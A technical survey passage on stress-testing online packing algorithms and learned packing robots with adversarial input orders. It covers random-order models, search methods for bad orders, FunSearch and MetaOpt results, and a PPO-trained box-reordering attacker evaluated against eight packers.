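Research on online algorithms uses a few standard models of how inputs arrive. In the adversarial-order model, an attacker picks both the inputs and their order. In the random-order model, the attacker picks the inputs, but they arrive in a uniformly random order. In the independent-draws model, every input comes from the same probability distribution, regardless of earlier inputs. In sample-based models, the algorithm first sees a random sample of the inputs, and the rest arrive in an order that the attacker fixed either before the sample was drawn or after seeing it.

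Soto and Valdevenito compare most of these models on the secretary problem. An employer interviews $n$ candidates one at a time, must accept or reject each on the spot, and succeeds only by hiring the best one. In the sample-based versions, the employer cannot hire anyone from the sample.

| Order of the candidates | Best possible guarantee of success | With 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/e | 37% |
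| Fixed by an attacker before the sample is drawn | 1/4 | 25% |
| Chosen by an attacker who has seen the sample | 1/4 | 25% |
| Adversarial, without a sample | 1/n | 1% |

Under adversarial order, the employer can do no better than pick a candidate at random. A sample makes the guarantee much better, even if the attacker has seen it too. A trained packing policy is like an employer with a sample, because it has learned from its training data roughly which boxes to expect but not their order.

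Some guarantees hold even when the attacker chooses the order adaptively. *Optimal Contention Resolution from Samples* (2026) surveys a related problem in which an algorithm collects rewards that arrive one at a time, with limits on which ones it may combine. If the attacker fixes the order in advance, an algorithm with one earlier sample of each reward can secure half of what a planner with foresight would get. If the attacker adapts the order, the algorithm can still secure a constant share, however many rewards there are.

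A guarantee for adversarial order also holds for random order, because every shuffle is an order the attacker could have chosen. A guarantee for random order also holds for independent draws, because shuffling such draws leaves their distribution unchanged. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2025) uses these two arguments to rank the three models.

Known results for Best Fit follow this ranking. Its ratio is 1.7 under adversarial order, and *Bin Packing under Random-Order* proves that it is above 1.144 and below 1.5 under random order. The lower bound comes from drawing items independently from a suitable mix of seven sizes, for which Best Fit uses about 14.4% more bins than the optimum in the long run. By the ranking, its random-order ratio must be at least that high.

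The guarantees do not carry over in the other direction, from independent draws to shuffled lists. Bernasconi and colleagues construct an algorithm that chooses between two actions at each of $T$ steps. It plays the first action until a loss repeats, then starts a sound learning method. If the losses are independent draws from the values $1/T, 2/T, \dots, 1$, a repeat comes within about $2\sqrt{T}$ steps on average, or 200 steps when $T$ is 10,000. But if an attacker supplies each value once and the list is then shuffled, no loss repeats, so the algorithm plays the first action for all 10,000 steps. Its total loss is about 5,000, while the second action would have given a loss of zero.

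The example is contrived, and Bernasconi and colleagues give a general way to adapt methods designed for independent draws to inputs that arrive in random order. For a packing robot, the difference between drawing boxes at random and shuffling a recorded day's boxes is therefore probably small.

### Buffers give the packer a choice

Some packing robots have a buffer that holds a few boxes within reach, so the robot can choose which one to pack next. *SHORE* (Shi and Majewicz Fey, 2026) describes the arrival order as outside the robot's control, except for the reordering that the buffer allows. A buffer therefore reduces the attacker's control over the order in which boxes are packed.

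Suppose the packer still places the five items of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 by Best Fit, but can choose among three waiting items. Because there are only two sizes, at least two of the three must be the same size. If the packer places those two first, it needs only two bins, whatever order the items arrive in.

A buffer of two is not enough to avoid a third bin. The attacker first sends a 2 and a 3. If the packer takes the 2, the attacker sends another 3, and if the packer takes the 3, the attacker sends another 2. Either way, the second item it takes differs from the first, so the packer needs a third bin. A packer that chooses its first item by a coin flip avoids the third bin half of the time against a fixed attacker, which must choose the third item without seeing the flip. Against an adaptive attacker, it still needs three bins every time.

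In *SAR*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that picks a box from a buffer of waiting boxes and then a position for it. On randomly generated boxes, it reached 88.5% utilization without a choice of box, 91.6% with three waiting boxes and 92.5% with five. In a related test with three waiting boxes, replacing the learned choice with a fixed rule lowered utilization from 90.6% to 87.8%, so the benefit of a buffer depends on choosing well. These streams had no attacker, so the figures do not measure how much a buffer would reduce the effect of an order attack.

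To attack a robot that picks boxes from a buffer, an evaluator has to give the attacker control over boxes that have not yet reached the buffer. Rearranging the boxes already in it should have no effect, since the robot can pick any of them, unless the policy's choice depends on where in the buffer a box waits. The policy of Lei and colleagues receives that position as an input, and shuffling the buffer between decisions would be an easy way to test whether it affects the policy's choices.

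## Finding bad inputs by enumeration, shuffling and search

After deciding what the attacker may change, an evaluator has to find a sequence within those limits that makes the policy fail. Several methods do this without a trained attacker, and most need only a way to run the policy on a chosen order and record its score.

### Trying every order

For a small case, the evaluator can run the policy on every order and find the worst order, the average and the share of failures exactly. Albers and colleagues use such a count in a proof about six items, three slightly larger than half a bin and three slightly smaller. The items fit into three bins, but Best Fit uses a fourth in at least 440 of their 720 orders, so on average it uses at least 1.2 times as many bins as the optimum.

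The time needed to test every order grows quickly with the number of boxes. Ten different boxes have 3.6 million orders. If a policy takes 10 milliseconds per placement, running every order from an empty container takes about 100 hours. A program that saves the container after each placement and branches from there runs each shared beginning only once, which cuts the time to about 27 hours. If the policy sees upcoming boxes, orders can share a beginning only where those boxes also match. An eleventh box makes the job about eleven times as long.

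Repeated sizes reduce the work far more. Twenty boxes of two kinds, ten of each, have only 184,756 distinct orders. The program can also skip an opening sequence if an earlier one left the container packed the same way with the same boxes still to come, because a deterministic policy will place the remaining boxes the same way if they arrive in the same order.

### Shuffling at random

For longer lists, the simplest test is to shuffle the inputs many times. If a share $p$ of all orders is bad, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent shuffles is bad is

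$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of bad orders | 100 shuffles | 1,000 shuffles | 10,000 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a fraction $p$ of orders are bad, about $3/p$ shuffles give a 95% chance of finding one. Conversely, if 10,000 shuffles turn up no bad order, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 orders are bad.

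That can still leave out a serious failure. In the earlier example from *Random-Order Models*, with 500 items just under half a bin and 500 just over, Best Fit uses 750 bins instead of 500 if all the smaller items come first. If the items of each kind are identical, this is the only order out of about 2.7 × 10<sup>299</sup> that uses 750 bins, so random shuffling has almost no chance of finding it. But a warehouse could easily produce it if all the boxes of the smaller product arrive before those of the larger one.

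An average over shuffles hides even more of the bad results. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) warns that a rule's good results elsewhere can mask poor results on rare but critical inputs, especially when the test inputs are random samples. An evaluator who shuffles should therefore record the worst scores as well as the mean. Shuffling is still worth doing first because it takes little compute and the mean provides a baseline for comparing later attacks.

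### Local search and beam search

Local search starts from a shuffled order and makes small changes to find orders on which the policy does worse. In the version below, each change swaps two boxes, and the search keeps the swap unless the policy's utilization rises.

```
worst = none
repeat R times:
    order = a random order that the attacker could produce
    score = utilization(policy, order)
    repeat K times:
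        new = order with two randomly chosen boxes exchanged
        if the attacker could not produce new:
            skip to the next exchange
        new_score = utilization(policy, new)
        if new_score <= score:
            order, score = new, new_score
    if worst is none or score < worst.score:
        worst = (order, score)
return worst
```

With 20 restarts and 500 exchanges each, this search needs about as many runs as 10,000 shuffles, but it can find much worse orders. In the 1,000-item example, the number of bins that Best Fit uses is 500 plus the number of bins that hold two small items. Exchanging a large item with a small one that comes later never lowers that number. A search that accepts ties can therefore reach the 750-bin order from any shuffle without ever lowering the bin count, although it may need many more than 500 exchanges.

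On most problems, the search can get stuck at an order that no single exchange makes worse for the policy, even though a very different order would be worse. Restarting from different orders helps, and so does simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an exchange that makes the order easier for the policy, especially early in the search.

Changing item sizes as well makes the search more difficult, because larger items are not always harder to pack. With bins of capacity 1, Albers and colleagues give the list 0.36, 0.65, 0.34, 0.38, 0.28, 0.35, 0.62, for which Best Fit uses four bins. If the third item grows from 0.34 to 0.36, Best Fit uses only three. The larger item no longer fits beside the 0.65, and the resulting packing happens to fill all three bins exactly.

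Beam search builds an order from the front instead of altering a complete one. At each step, it extends every beginning it has kept with each box the attacker could serve next, runs the policy for one step on each result, and keeps the most damaging beginnings, say 100. This suits an attacker who chooses each box from a visible window. For 50 boxes, a window of 5 and 100 beginnings, the search takes at most 25,000 placements, the same number as 500 complete runs.

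It is difficult to score the beginning of an order before the damage has appeared. In the five-item example from the first section, the good order 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 and the bad order 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 have the same number of bins open until the last item arrives, so a beam search that counts open bins gives them equal scores until then. Counting the space that no remaining item can fill works better, because the bad order wastes one unit at its second step. For a robot, a similar score could count gaps that are too small for any remaining box. If the policy has a preview, the search must also choose the previewed boxes before it can simulate the next placement.

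According to *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, a rule often performs poorly on many different types of input, and a single counterexample seldom covers them all. Keeping several different bad orders, such as one from each restart, is therefore more useful for understanding a weakness than keeping only one.

### Exact optimization

The methods so far only run the policy. Exact optimization also uses a description of how it decides. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, present a tool called MetaOpt that puts both the rule and the optimum into one mathematical problem. For packing, that problem is

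$$\max_{I \in C}\ \left[A(I) - \mathrm{OPT}(I)\right],$$

where $C$ is the set of lists that the attacker may use, and $A(I)$ and $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ are the numbers of bins that the rule and the optimum need.

To model a packing rule, the evaluator defines a yes-or-no variable for every pair of item and bin, then adds constraints that leave only the bin the rule would choose. First Fit, for instance, puts each item in the first bin that has room, so an item may enter the third bin only if it does not fit in the first two. The optimum needs no such constraints, because a smaller $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ makes the difference larger, so a solver that maximizes the difference also finds the best packing. In an order attack on classical bin packing, $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ is constant and can be omitted from the objective. Additional yes-or-no variables record which item arrives at each step.

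Namyar and colleagues applied MetaOpt to a packing rule that first sorts the items from largest to smallest. Arrival order cannot affect this rule, so MetaOpt chose the item sizes instead. It found a list of items that fits into six bins but that the rule packs into eight, an example that theorists had reached only after decades of work. For items with two dimensions, such as processor and memory use, it found twelve items that fit into four bins while a version of the rule uses eight. The best earlier example with an optimum of four bins took 24 items and made the rule use only six. The pattern in MetaOpt's examples led to a proof that, for every optimum above one bin, this version can need at least twice the optimum.

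Their work on network switches is closer to an order attack. An ideal switch always sends the waiting packet with the highest priority. SP-PIFO is a faster rule that approximates this with a few simple queues. MetaOpt found packet sequences in which SP-PIFO delayed the most urgent packets three times as long as the ideal switch would. In these sequences, many low-priority packets arrive before a high-priority one. Namyar and colleagues then gave each priority range its own group of queues, which made the gap between SP-PIFO and the ideal switch 2.5 times smaller.

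The same method can compare two rules without computing an optimum. A second approximate rule, AIFO, uses a single queue and turns some packets away. On one sequence of 18 packets, AIFO put an urgent packet behind a less urgent one 37 times and SP-PIFO did so 6 times. On another sequence, the counts were 11 for AIFO and 24 for SP-PIFO. An input that is bad for one policy may therefore be fairly good for another, so attacking only one of two candidates will bias the comparison.

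In tests on rules for routing network traffic, MetaOpt also found gaps 1.7 to 17 times larger than the best of three black-box methods (random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing). Those methods got stuck and improved only slightly over many hours. Unlike MetaOpt, they had no information about the rule or the network.

Namyar and colleagues' method requires the rule to have a compact mathematical form, which Best Fit has and a large neural network does not. On large computer networks, they had to divide the problem into parts and stop each calculation after 20 minutes, so the gaps they report there are lower bounds on the worst case. A later tool, MetaEase, analyzes a rule's source code to find bad inputs. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) reports that both tools can take minutes to hours even on small cases.

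Finding the worst case for a small problem takes less computation, but Karimi and colleagues have evidence that larger problems may behave differently. They asked a language model to write rules for several problems, scored each rule by the largest gap that MetaEase could find on small inputs, and then tested the rules on larger inputs. In a two-dimensional online packing problem, these rules did worse than plain First Fit on 11% of the inputs, compared with 0.08% for rules that the same model wrote with feedback from the whole distribution of inputs. The experiment concerns designing rules, so it is only indirect evidence about testing them, but it suggests that trying every order of ten boxes is a poor guide to how a policy handles fifty.

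### Items that are bad in almost every order

An attacker can also look for a set of items that a policy packs badly in most orders, so that a random shuffle usually exposes the failure. Nikoleit and colleagues did this for Best Fit. They scored each candidate set by shuffling it 10,000 times, averaging the number of bins Best Fit used, and dividing by the optimum, which they computed with a solver. When the optimum is two bins and Best Fit uses two or three, the standard error of this score is at most 0.0025, so the search can distinguish sets with fairly similar scores.

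Two kinds of search were each run 30 times. The first, a local search, added random noise to 13 item sizes and reduced the noise over three minutes. Its best score was 1.478. The second was FunSearch, a 2023 method in which a language model rewrites short programs. Here each program prints a list of items. The model is given an earlier program and asked for a similar one that scores higher, and every program that runs is stored in a database with its score. The best program scored 1.497.

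Local search produced 13 sizes with no visible pattern, starting 0.003, 0.005, 0.006, 0.007, 0.021, which offered no starting point for refinement by hand. The program started from the list 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, which fills two bins exactly, then replaced the 0.8 with seven items of 0.114 and the 0.4 with five items of 0.08. In other words, it takes a perfect packing and cuts some of the items into equal pieces, so that pieces from different bins are likely to mix. A reader can see from this what to try next, such as other numbers of pieces. Nikoleit and colleagues simplified the program by hand until one bin's worth of items had size $1/a$ and the other's had size $1/b$.

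In whole numbers, the final family has bins of capacity $m(m+1)$, with $m$ items of size $m+1$ and $m+1$ items of size $m$. Each group fills one bin exactly, so the optimum is two bins. The five-item example is the case $m=2$.

A bin that contains both sizes can never be exactly full. Suppose it held $x$ larger and $y$ smaller items, with

$$x(m+1) + ym = m(m+1).$$

Then $m$ would have to divide $x(m+1)$, and since $m$ and $m+1$ have no common factor, $m$ would have to divide $x$. But $m$ larger items already fill the bin and leave no room for a smaller one. The items fill two bins exactly, so a single mixed bin forces a third.

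Best Fit avoids a mixed bin only if the first $m$ items all have the same size, because any $m$ items fit into one bin and Best Fit never opens a second bin for an item that fits in the first. If the first $m$ items are all larger, they fill the bin, and the rest can arrive in only one order. If they are all smaller, they leave a space of $m$, which only the last smaller item can use. That item can arrive in any of the $m+1$ remaining positions, which gives $m+1$ orders. So Best Fit uses only two bins in $m+2$ of the $\binom{2m+1}{m}$ orders.

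It never needs four. Best Fit opens a bin only for an item that fits in none of the others, so any two of its bins together hold more than one bin's capacity. Four bins would hold more than two bins' capacity, which is more than there is to pack. The average over all orders, divided by the optimum, is therefore exactly

$$\frac{3}{2} - \frac{m+2}{2\binom{2m+1}{m}}.$$

| $m$ | Items | Distinct orders | Orders that need only two bins | Average divided by optimum |
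|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 35 | 5 | 1.429 |
| 4 | 9 | 126 | 6 | 1.476 |
| 6 | 13 | 1,716 | 8 | 1.498 |
| 10 | 21 | 352,716 | 12 | 1.49998 |

The value for $m=2$ equals the bound of 1.3 that Albers and colleagues proved with a different set of five items. As $m$ grows, the average approaches 1.5. In the row for $m=6$, local search with 13 items stopped at 1.478, although 13 items can reach 1.498.

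Nikoleit and colleagues present a bound of 1.5 as an improvement on 1.3, but Epstein and Levin had already published the same family and bound in 2025, so the language model helped to rediscover a known result. It was more useful on other problems. For a standard knapsack algorithm, local search found a list with a score of 1.93, while FunSearch found one with a score of 647. FunSearch also failed on some problems, and its results depended on its starting program. In packing, it made more progress from a program with a loop than from a fixed list of numbers, which it tended to replace with other fixed numbers.

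Best Fit's worst-case ratio in random order is between 1.5 and 1.7, the upper limit being its guarantee for adversarial order. This gap still appears to be open. Searching more lists that fit into two bins cannot narrow it, because Best Fit never uses more than three bins on such a list. Raising the lower bound requires lists that need at least three bins.

These figures are absolute ratios, which cover short lists as well as long ones. One extra bin is a 50% loss on a list that fits into two bins but hardly matters on a list that needs hundreds, so researchers also study the asymptotic ratio, which covers only lists with a very large optimum. For Best Fit in random order, the asymptotic ratio is lower. It lies between the limits of 1.144 and 1.5 given earlier, and Epstein and Levin have since raised the lower limit to 1.1558.

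The lower limits come from exact calculation instead of shuffling. If items come in only a few sizes, Best Fit's open bins can be in only a limited number of states, and the probabilities of those states give the long-run average. Shuffling a list of about a million items had already suggested 1.144, but the proof in *Bin Packing under Random-Order* needed a model with seven sizes and 357 states. Epstein and Levin's model has 19 sizes and 10,751 states.

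### Packing rules written by language models

Earlier work used FunSearch to write packing rules rather than to find bad inputs for them. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) analyzes those rules. One of them, c12, packs items with sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 into bins of 150. It puts an item in a bin if that would leave at most 7 units free, and otherwise looks for a bin where more than 21 units would stay free. Because no item is smaller than 20, a bin with less than 20 units free can't take another item. c12 leaves a bin in that state only when at most 7 units are wasted.

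On lists of 500 items, c12 uses about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit, but on lists of fewer than 90 items it uses more. This is because it keeps bins open for later items, which often never arrive when the list is short.

A second rule, c14, was much harder to explain. Its formula makes a bin's score depend on the bin next to it, and Herrmann and Pallez understood it only after comparing its choices with those of simpler rules, item by item. In this respect it was no more readable than a neural network, though it is only a few lines of code. Reading a program explains how it works only if the idea behind it is simple, as it was for the program that generated bad inputs.

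Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a rule with two thresholds based on the same principle. With thresholds tuned to each distribution, it used 0.7% fewer bins than c12 and 0.1% fewer than c14. The tuning took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed up to millions of queries to a language model. The evolved rules also did badly when the distribution of sizes changed, and Herrmann and Pallez report that a 2025 benchmark study by Sim and colleagues found the same. The two-threshold rule is not robust either, because it needs new thresholds for each distribution, but it is easy to adjust.

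Understanding a rule makes it easy to attack. For example, c12 does badly on a long run of items of size 20, the smallest it was designed for. After six of them a bin has 30 units left. A seventh would leave 10, which c12 avoids, so it opens a new bin. For 420 such items it uses 70 bins, while Best Fit uses 60. This attack depends on choosing the items, however, and reordering an ordinary list might do much less harm.

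Karimi and colleagues found a similar gamble in a different problem, where a rule must accept or reject requests for a processor's limited capacity. A language model wrote rules to maximize average performance, and these rules rejected low-value requests to save capacity for better ones. On 7.5% of real request streams, they did worse than accepting requests as they came, mostly because the streams were short and the better requests never arrived. An evaluator can test for this weakness without any search by cutting the stream off early.

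Their remedy is to score each new rule by the difference between its result and an existing rule's result on the same input, averaged over the worst 5% of inputs. In a packing problem with real cloud computing workloads, the rules written this way used 8.5% fewer machines on average than the existing rule, and no more on any workload tested. In the two-dimensional online packing problem, however, none of five attempts produced a rule that passed the statistical test for improvement. Even a pass would apply only to inputs from the tested distribution, so it would offer no protection against an attacker who picks the order.

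### When a search finds nothing

A completed enumeration, or an exact solver that runs to the end on a complete model, proves that no allowed order is worse than the worst one it found. Random shuffles give an upper bound on how common bad orders are, as long as future orders are random too. Local search and beam search don't give that bound, because they don't sample orders evenly. If they find no failure, the evaluator knows only that this search found none with this much computing time. Even for Best Fit, a simple rule, thirty runs of local search missed a better set of 13 items.

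An evaluator can at least measure how strong a search is by trying it on a problem with a known answer. Best Fit with the 1,000 items is convenient because its worst order is known to use 750 bins. If a search finds no order that uses more than 600, its failure to find a bad order for a learned policy is little evidence that none exists.

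## Training an attacker to reorder items for a packing robot

The searches in the previous section look for bad orders of one list. A conveyor brings different boxes every day, so an evaluator would have to repeat the search for each new stream. The attacker also may not be able to see the boxes beyond its visible window. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, which they call a permutation-based attacker, to reorder boxes as they arrive. Training takes many simulated runs, but afterwards the attacker can reorder any new stream with one short calculation per box.

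### Why moving one box is enough

At step $t$, the attacker observes the packed container $C_t$ and the window $B_t$ of the next $N$ boxes, then moves one box to the front for the packing policy, or packer, to place. The packer receives the reward $r_t$ and the attacker receives $-r_t$. The packer's only reward is the final utilization, so if the packer finishes at 45% utilization, the attacker receives −0.45.

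A window of 20 boxes has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, but the attacker chooses among only 20 moves. Pan and colleagues justify this with the equation

$$V(C_t, B'_t) = r_t + V(C_{t+1}, B'_{t+1}),$$

where $B'_t$ is the window after the attacker's move and $V$ is the total reward that the packer will collect from that point on. The packer places only the front box, so that box alone determines $r_t$ and the next container $C_{t+1}$. The other boxes matter only as part of the next window, and there the attacker can again bring any of them to the front.

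The argument holds exactly only for a packer that sees just the front box. A packer that also sees upcoming boxes may place the front box differently depending on what follows it. When Pan and colleagues gave their own packer this preview, they also gave its network each upcoming box's position in the line. Against such a packer, an attacker that moves only one box is weaker than one that can also reorder the others.

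Packing stops when the front box has no feasible position, even if another box in the window would fit. The attacker can therefore start with boxes that lead the packer to break up the free space, then end the packing with a large box that fits in none of the remaining gaps.

### How the network scores the window

The attacker is a small transformer, the type of network that large language models use. A transformer accepts lists of any length, which suits a container that gains a box at every step. The attacker scores the window as follows.

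1. One layer converts the size and position of each packed box into a list of 64 numbers. A separate layer does the same for the size of each upcoming box.
2. An attention layer adds to each box's list a weighted mixture of the other boxes' lists. This matters because a wide box is dangerous only if the container has no flat area wide enough for it, so its score has to depend on the boxes already packed.
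3. The network averages the lists of all boxes, packed and upcoming, into a summary $\bar{x}$. It then compares this summary with the list $x_i$ of each upcoming box $i$.

The comparison gives a score $y_i$, which the network turns into a probability:

$$y_i = \frac{\bar{x} \cdot x_i}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad \pi(i) = \frac{e^{c \tanh(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{c \tanh(y_j)}}.$$

The function $\tanh$ squeezes each score into the range from −1 to 1, and the constant $c$ controls how far apart the probabilities can be. For example, if $c = 3$ and three boxes have squeezed scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, the attacker serves them with probabilities of about 90%, 8% and 1%. No box can be more than $e^{2c}$ times as likely as another, which is about 400 times here. The attacker therefore occasionally tries even boxes with low scores, and it needs this variety to discover better moves during training.

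### Training by PPO

The attacker receives a reward only when packing stops, often after 20 or 30 moves, so the training algorithm has to determine which of those moves made the packing worse. Pan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method from 2017. Alongside the attacker, PPO trains a second network that uses the current container and window to predict how much reward the attacker will receive.

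Suppose this network predicts −0.60, which means a final utilization of 60%. The attacker then moves a box to the front, and packing ends at 45%, which is 0.15 better for the attacker than predicted. In the simplest version of the method, this difference is the move's advantage $A_t$. PPO makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

A single episode is weak evidence, however, since the packer may simply have met awkward boxes. PPO therefore limits how much one batch of episodes can change the attacker. It maximizes

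$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(q_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_t, 1-\kappa, 1+\kappa)\, A_t\right)\right],$$

where $q_t$ is the new probability of the move divided by the old one, and the clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\kappa$ and $1+\kappa$. With the common choice $\kappa = 0.2$, a successful move that had a probability of 20% earns no further credit above 24%. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so a move that keeps succeeding can still become dominant.

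For each update, Pan and colleagues ran 64 copies of the simulation for 30 steps each. That makes 1,920 placements, or roughly one container per copy. The complete procedure for testing an existing packer looks like this:

1. Fix the packer and give the attacker random starting weights.
2. Empty the container and draw $N$ boxes from the ordinary distribution.
3. Give the attacker the container and the window, draw one box according to its probabilities, and move that box to the front.
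4. Let the packer place the front box.
5. Draw a new box and add it to the end of the window.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the packer has no feasible position for the front box.
7. Give the attacker the negative of the final utilization, and update its weights by PPO.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for a set number of rounds.
9. Fix the attacker as well, and measure the packer's utilization on test sequences.

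The attacker needs no access to the packer's parameters, so the same procedure works on both a neural network and a simple geometric rule.

Each packer gets its own attacker because different packers leave different gaps, and a box that doesn't fit in one packer's container may fit easily in another's. Attacking only one packer would bias the comparison, as with the network switches in the previous section. With separate attackers, however, a packer can score well either because it is robust or because its attacker learned poorly.

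### Eight packers under attack

The main experiment, from 2023, used the 10-unit cube described earlier and boxes whose sides were whole numbers from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The simulation checked that each placement was stable. The test set had 3,000 sequences of 150 boxes. An average box has a volume of 27, so 150 would fill about four containers, and no packer was likely to run out. Pan and colleagues tested windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 on eight packers, which required 32 attackers. Every packer observed only the front box.

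Six of the packers followed hand-written rules.

| Rule | Where it puts the next box |
|---|---|
| Deep-bottom-left (DBL) | In the deepest, lowest and leftmost position that is feasible |
| OnlineBPH | In the first empty space that fits, after sorting the spaces in DBL order |
| Best-match-first (BMF) | Where the smallest margin remains around it |
| Least-surface-area (LSAH) | Where the packed boxes have the smallest total surface |
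| Heightmap minimization (HMM) | Where the occupied volume, as seen from the loading side, is smallest |
| Maximize-accessible-convex-space (MACS) | Where the most usable space remains for later, possibly large boxes |

The other two were learned. CDRL (constrained deep reinforcement learning) divides the container into a grid and works only with box sizes that fit the grid. PCT, the packing configuration tree of Zhao and colleagues, also handles sizes that vary continuously. The inner nodes of its tree are packed boxes, and its leaves are candidate placements for the current box. Hand-written geometric rules generate the leaves, and the learned part of PCT chooses among them. Placing a box turns a leaf into an inner node, adds new leaves and removes those that are no longer feasible. Pan and colleagues trained their own version of PCT.

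The table gives the average utilization in percent.

| Packer | No attack | Window 5 | Window 10 | Window 15 | Window 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | 76.6 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 50.9 | 40.5 |
| CDRL | 74.1 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| OnlineBPH | 64.1 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 29.8 | 22.4 |
| DBL | 63.6 | 40.4 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 |
| BMF | 62.0 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 |
| LSAH | 60.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 | 38.6 | 35.6 |
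| HMM | 56.1 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 43.4 | 40.4 |
| MACS | 53.0 | 43.0 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 38.3 |

The boxes are drawn independently, so reordering them at random would not change the averages in the first column. The losses therefore come from the attacker's choices, although the attacker also tends to pick small boxes when the window is large.

The ranking changed as the attack got stronger. PCT was the best packer without an attack and against windows of 5 and 10, but CDRL overtook it at 15 and was 10.5 points ahead at 20. PCT's utilization also became less consistent across sequences. Its standard deviation rose from 6.0 points without an attack to 15.3 against a window of 20, while CDRL's went from 7.3 to 7.1.

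The attack almost reversed the ranking of the six hand-written rules. In 13 of the 15 pairs of rules, the one that did better without an attack did worse against a window of 20. DBL lost two thirds of its utilization and placed an average of 8.5 boxes instead of 25.8. HMM started 7.5 points behind DBL but lost only 28% of its utilization, and it was the best hand-written rule at every window size.

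DBL may withstand the attack less well than MACS and HMM because it puts each box in the lowest free corner without considering the remaining space. MACS is designed to keep usable space open, and HMM avoids burying empty space under a box. These precautions may waste some room on an ordinary stream but help when an attacker picks the next box. The experiment does not test this explanation, and LSAH, which has no such precaution, also withstood the attack better than DBL.

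How much the change in ranking matters depends on how often hard orders occur. CDRL averages 2.5 points less than PCT on ordinary streams. It would have the higher average if more than about 19% of all streams were as hard for each packer as those from its own attacker with a window of 20.

Pan and colleagues report the spread across sequences but not across repeated training runs. With 3,000 sequences, the sampling error of each average is below 0.4 points, so it cannot explain the large differences, but a poorly trained attacker could. Reassuringly, utilization fell with every increase in window size for all eight packers. A larger window can only help an attacker, so a rise would have been evidence that one had failed to learn. Still, OnlineBPH lost only 3 points when the window grew from 5 to 10, then 14 points when it grew to 15, so the attacker with a window of 10 may have missed some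 of the most damaging orders. Because the search is incomplete, each packer's true worst-case utilization could be lower than the table shows.

### A preview did not protect PCT

In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues let PCT observe as many upcoming boxes as the attacker. With windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 boxes, PCT reached 64.9%, 55.7%, 48.6% and 41.9%. Each figure was within 3 points of its result when it saw only the front box.

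PCT made little use of the preview even without an attack. It filled 77.0% of the container with 20 boxes visible and 76.6% with only one. As the first section described, the planner that Zhao and colleagues later added to PCT gained far more from a preview of nine further boxes, so a packer that uses the preview better might also resist the attack better. But a preview is less reliable under attack because, although the boxes in it are real, the attacker can change their order again before the packer reaches them.

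### Boxes of continuous size

Pan and colleagues repeated the attack with a container of side 1 and boxes whose length and width could take any value from 0.1 to 0.5. Heights still came from five fixed values, because boxes of arbitrary height would rarely form a level surface for the next layer. CDRL cannot handle continuous sizes, and this test did not include HMM or MACS.

| Packer | No attack | Window 5 | Window 20 |
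|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | 65.6 | 47.7 | 30.4 |
| OnlineBPH | 49.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| DBL | 48.3 | 37.8 | 23.0 |
| LSAH | 47.5 | 38.7 | 27.1 |
| BMF | 42.1 | 27.5 | 14.1 |

PCT stayed ahead of the best hand-written rule at every window size, but its lead shrank from 16.5 points to 3.3. Without an attack, LSAH ranked third among the hand-written rules, but it was the best of them under every attack.

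BMF was now the weakest rule and lost two thirds of its utilization against a window of 20, compared with less than half in the main experiment. The box sizes probably explain this. BMF puts each box where it fits most tightly, which can often leave no gap when sizes are whole numbers but usually leaves a sliver narrower than 0.1 when they are continuous. No later box can fill that sliver. A packer's robustness to reordering can therefore depend on the kinds of boxes in the test, so a result for one product range may not carry over to another.

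### Four boxes in a small container

Pan and colleagues use a small example to show that sending the boxes smallest first is not always an attacker's best order, even though the large boxes then arrive when the container is already cluttered.

The container measures 2 × 2 × 2, and four boxes fill it exactly: a 1 × 2 × 2 slab, two 1 × 1 × 1 cubes and a 1 × 1 × 2 bar. If the packer cannot turn the boxes, the slab stands upright and fills the left or right half of the container, while the bar stands upright on one of the four floor squares.

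Pan and colleagues point out that a packer can still fill the container when sorting gives the order cube, cube, bar, slab. They recommend cube, bar, slab, cube instead, because the packer will have no room for the slab at the third step. Whether this happens depends on the packer, as two simple packers show. Squares 1 and 2 are in the left half of the floor, and squares 3 and 4 are in the right half. Both packers put a cube or a bar on the first square with enough height left, and the slab in the first empty half. Packer A checks the squares in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and packer B in the order 1, 3, 2, 4.

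| Order | Packer A | Packer B |
|---|---|---|
| Slab, cube, cube, bar | 100% | 100% |
| Cube, cube, bar, slab (sorted) | 100% | 50% |
| Cube, bar, slab, cube | 100% | 37.5% |

Packer B's results support the point about sorting. In the sorted order, the packer stacks both cubes on square 1 and puts the bar on square 3. Both halves are then partly occupied, and packing stops at 4 of the 8 units. In the last order, it puts a cube on square 1 and the bar on square 3, leaving no room for the slab after only 3 units.

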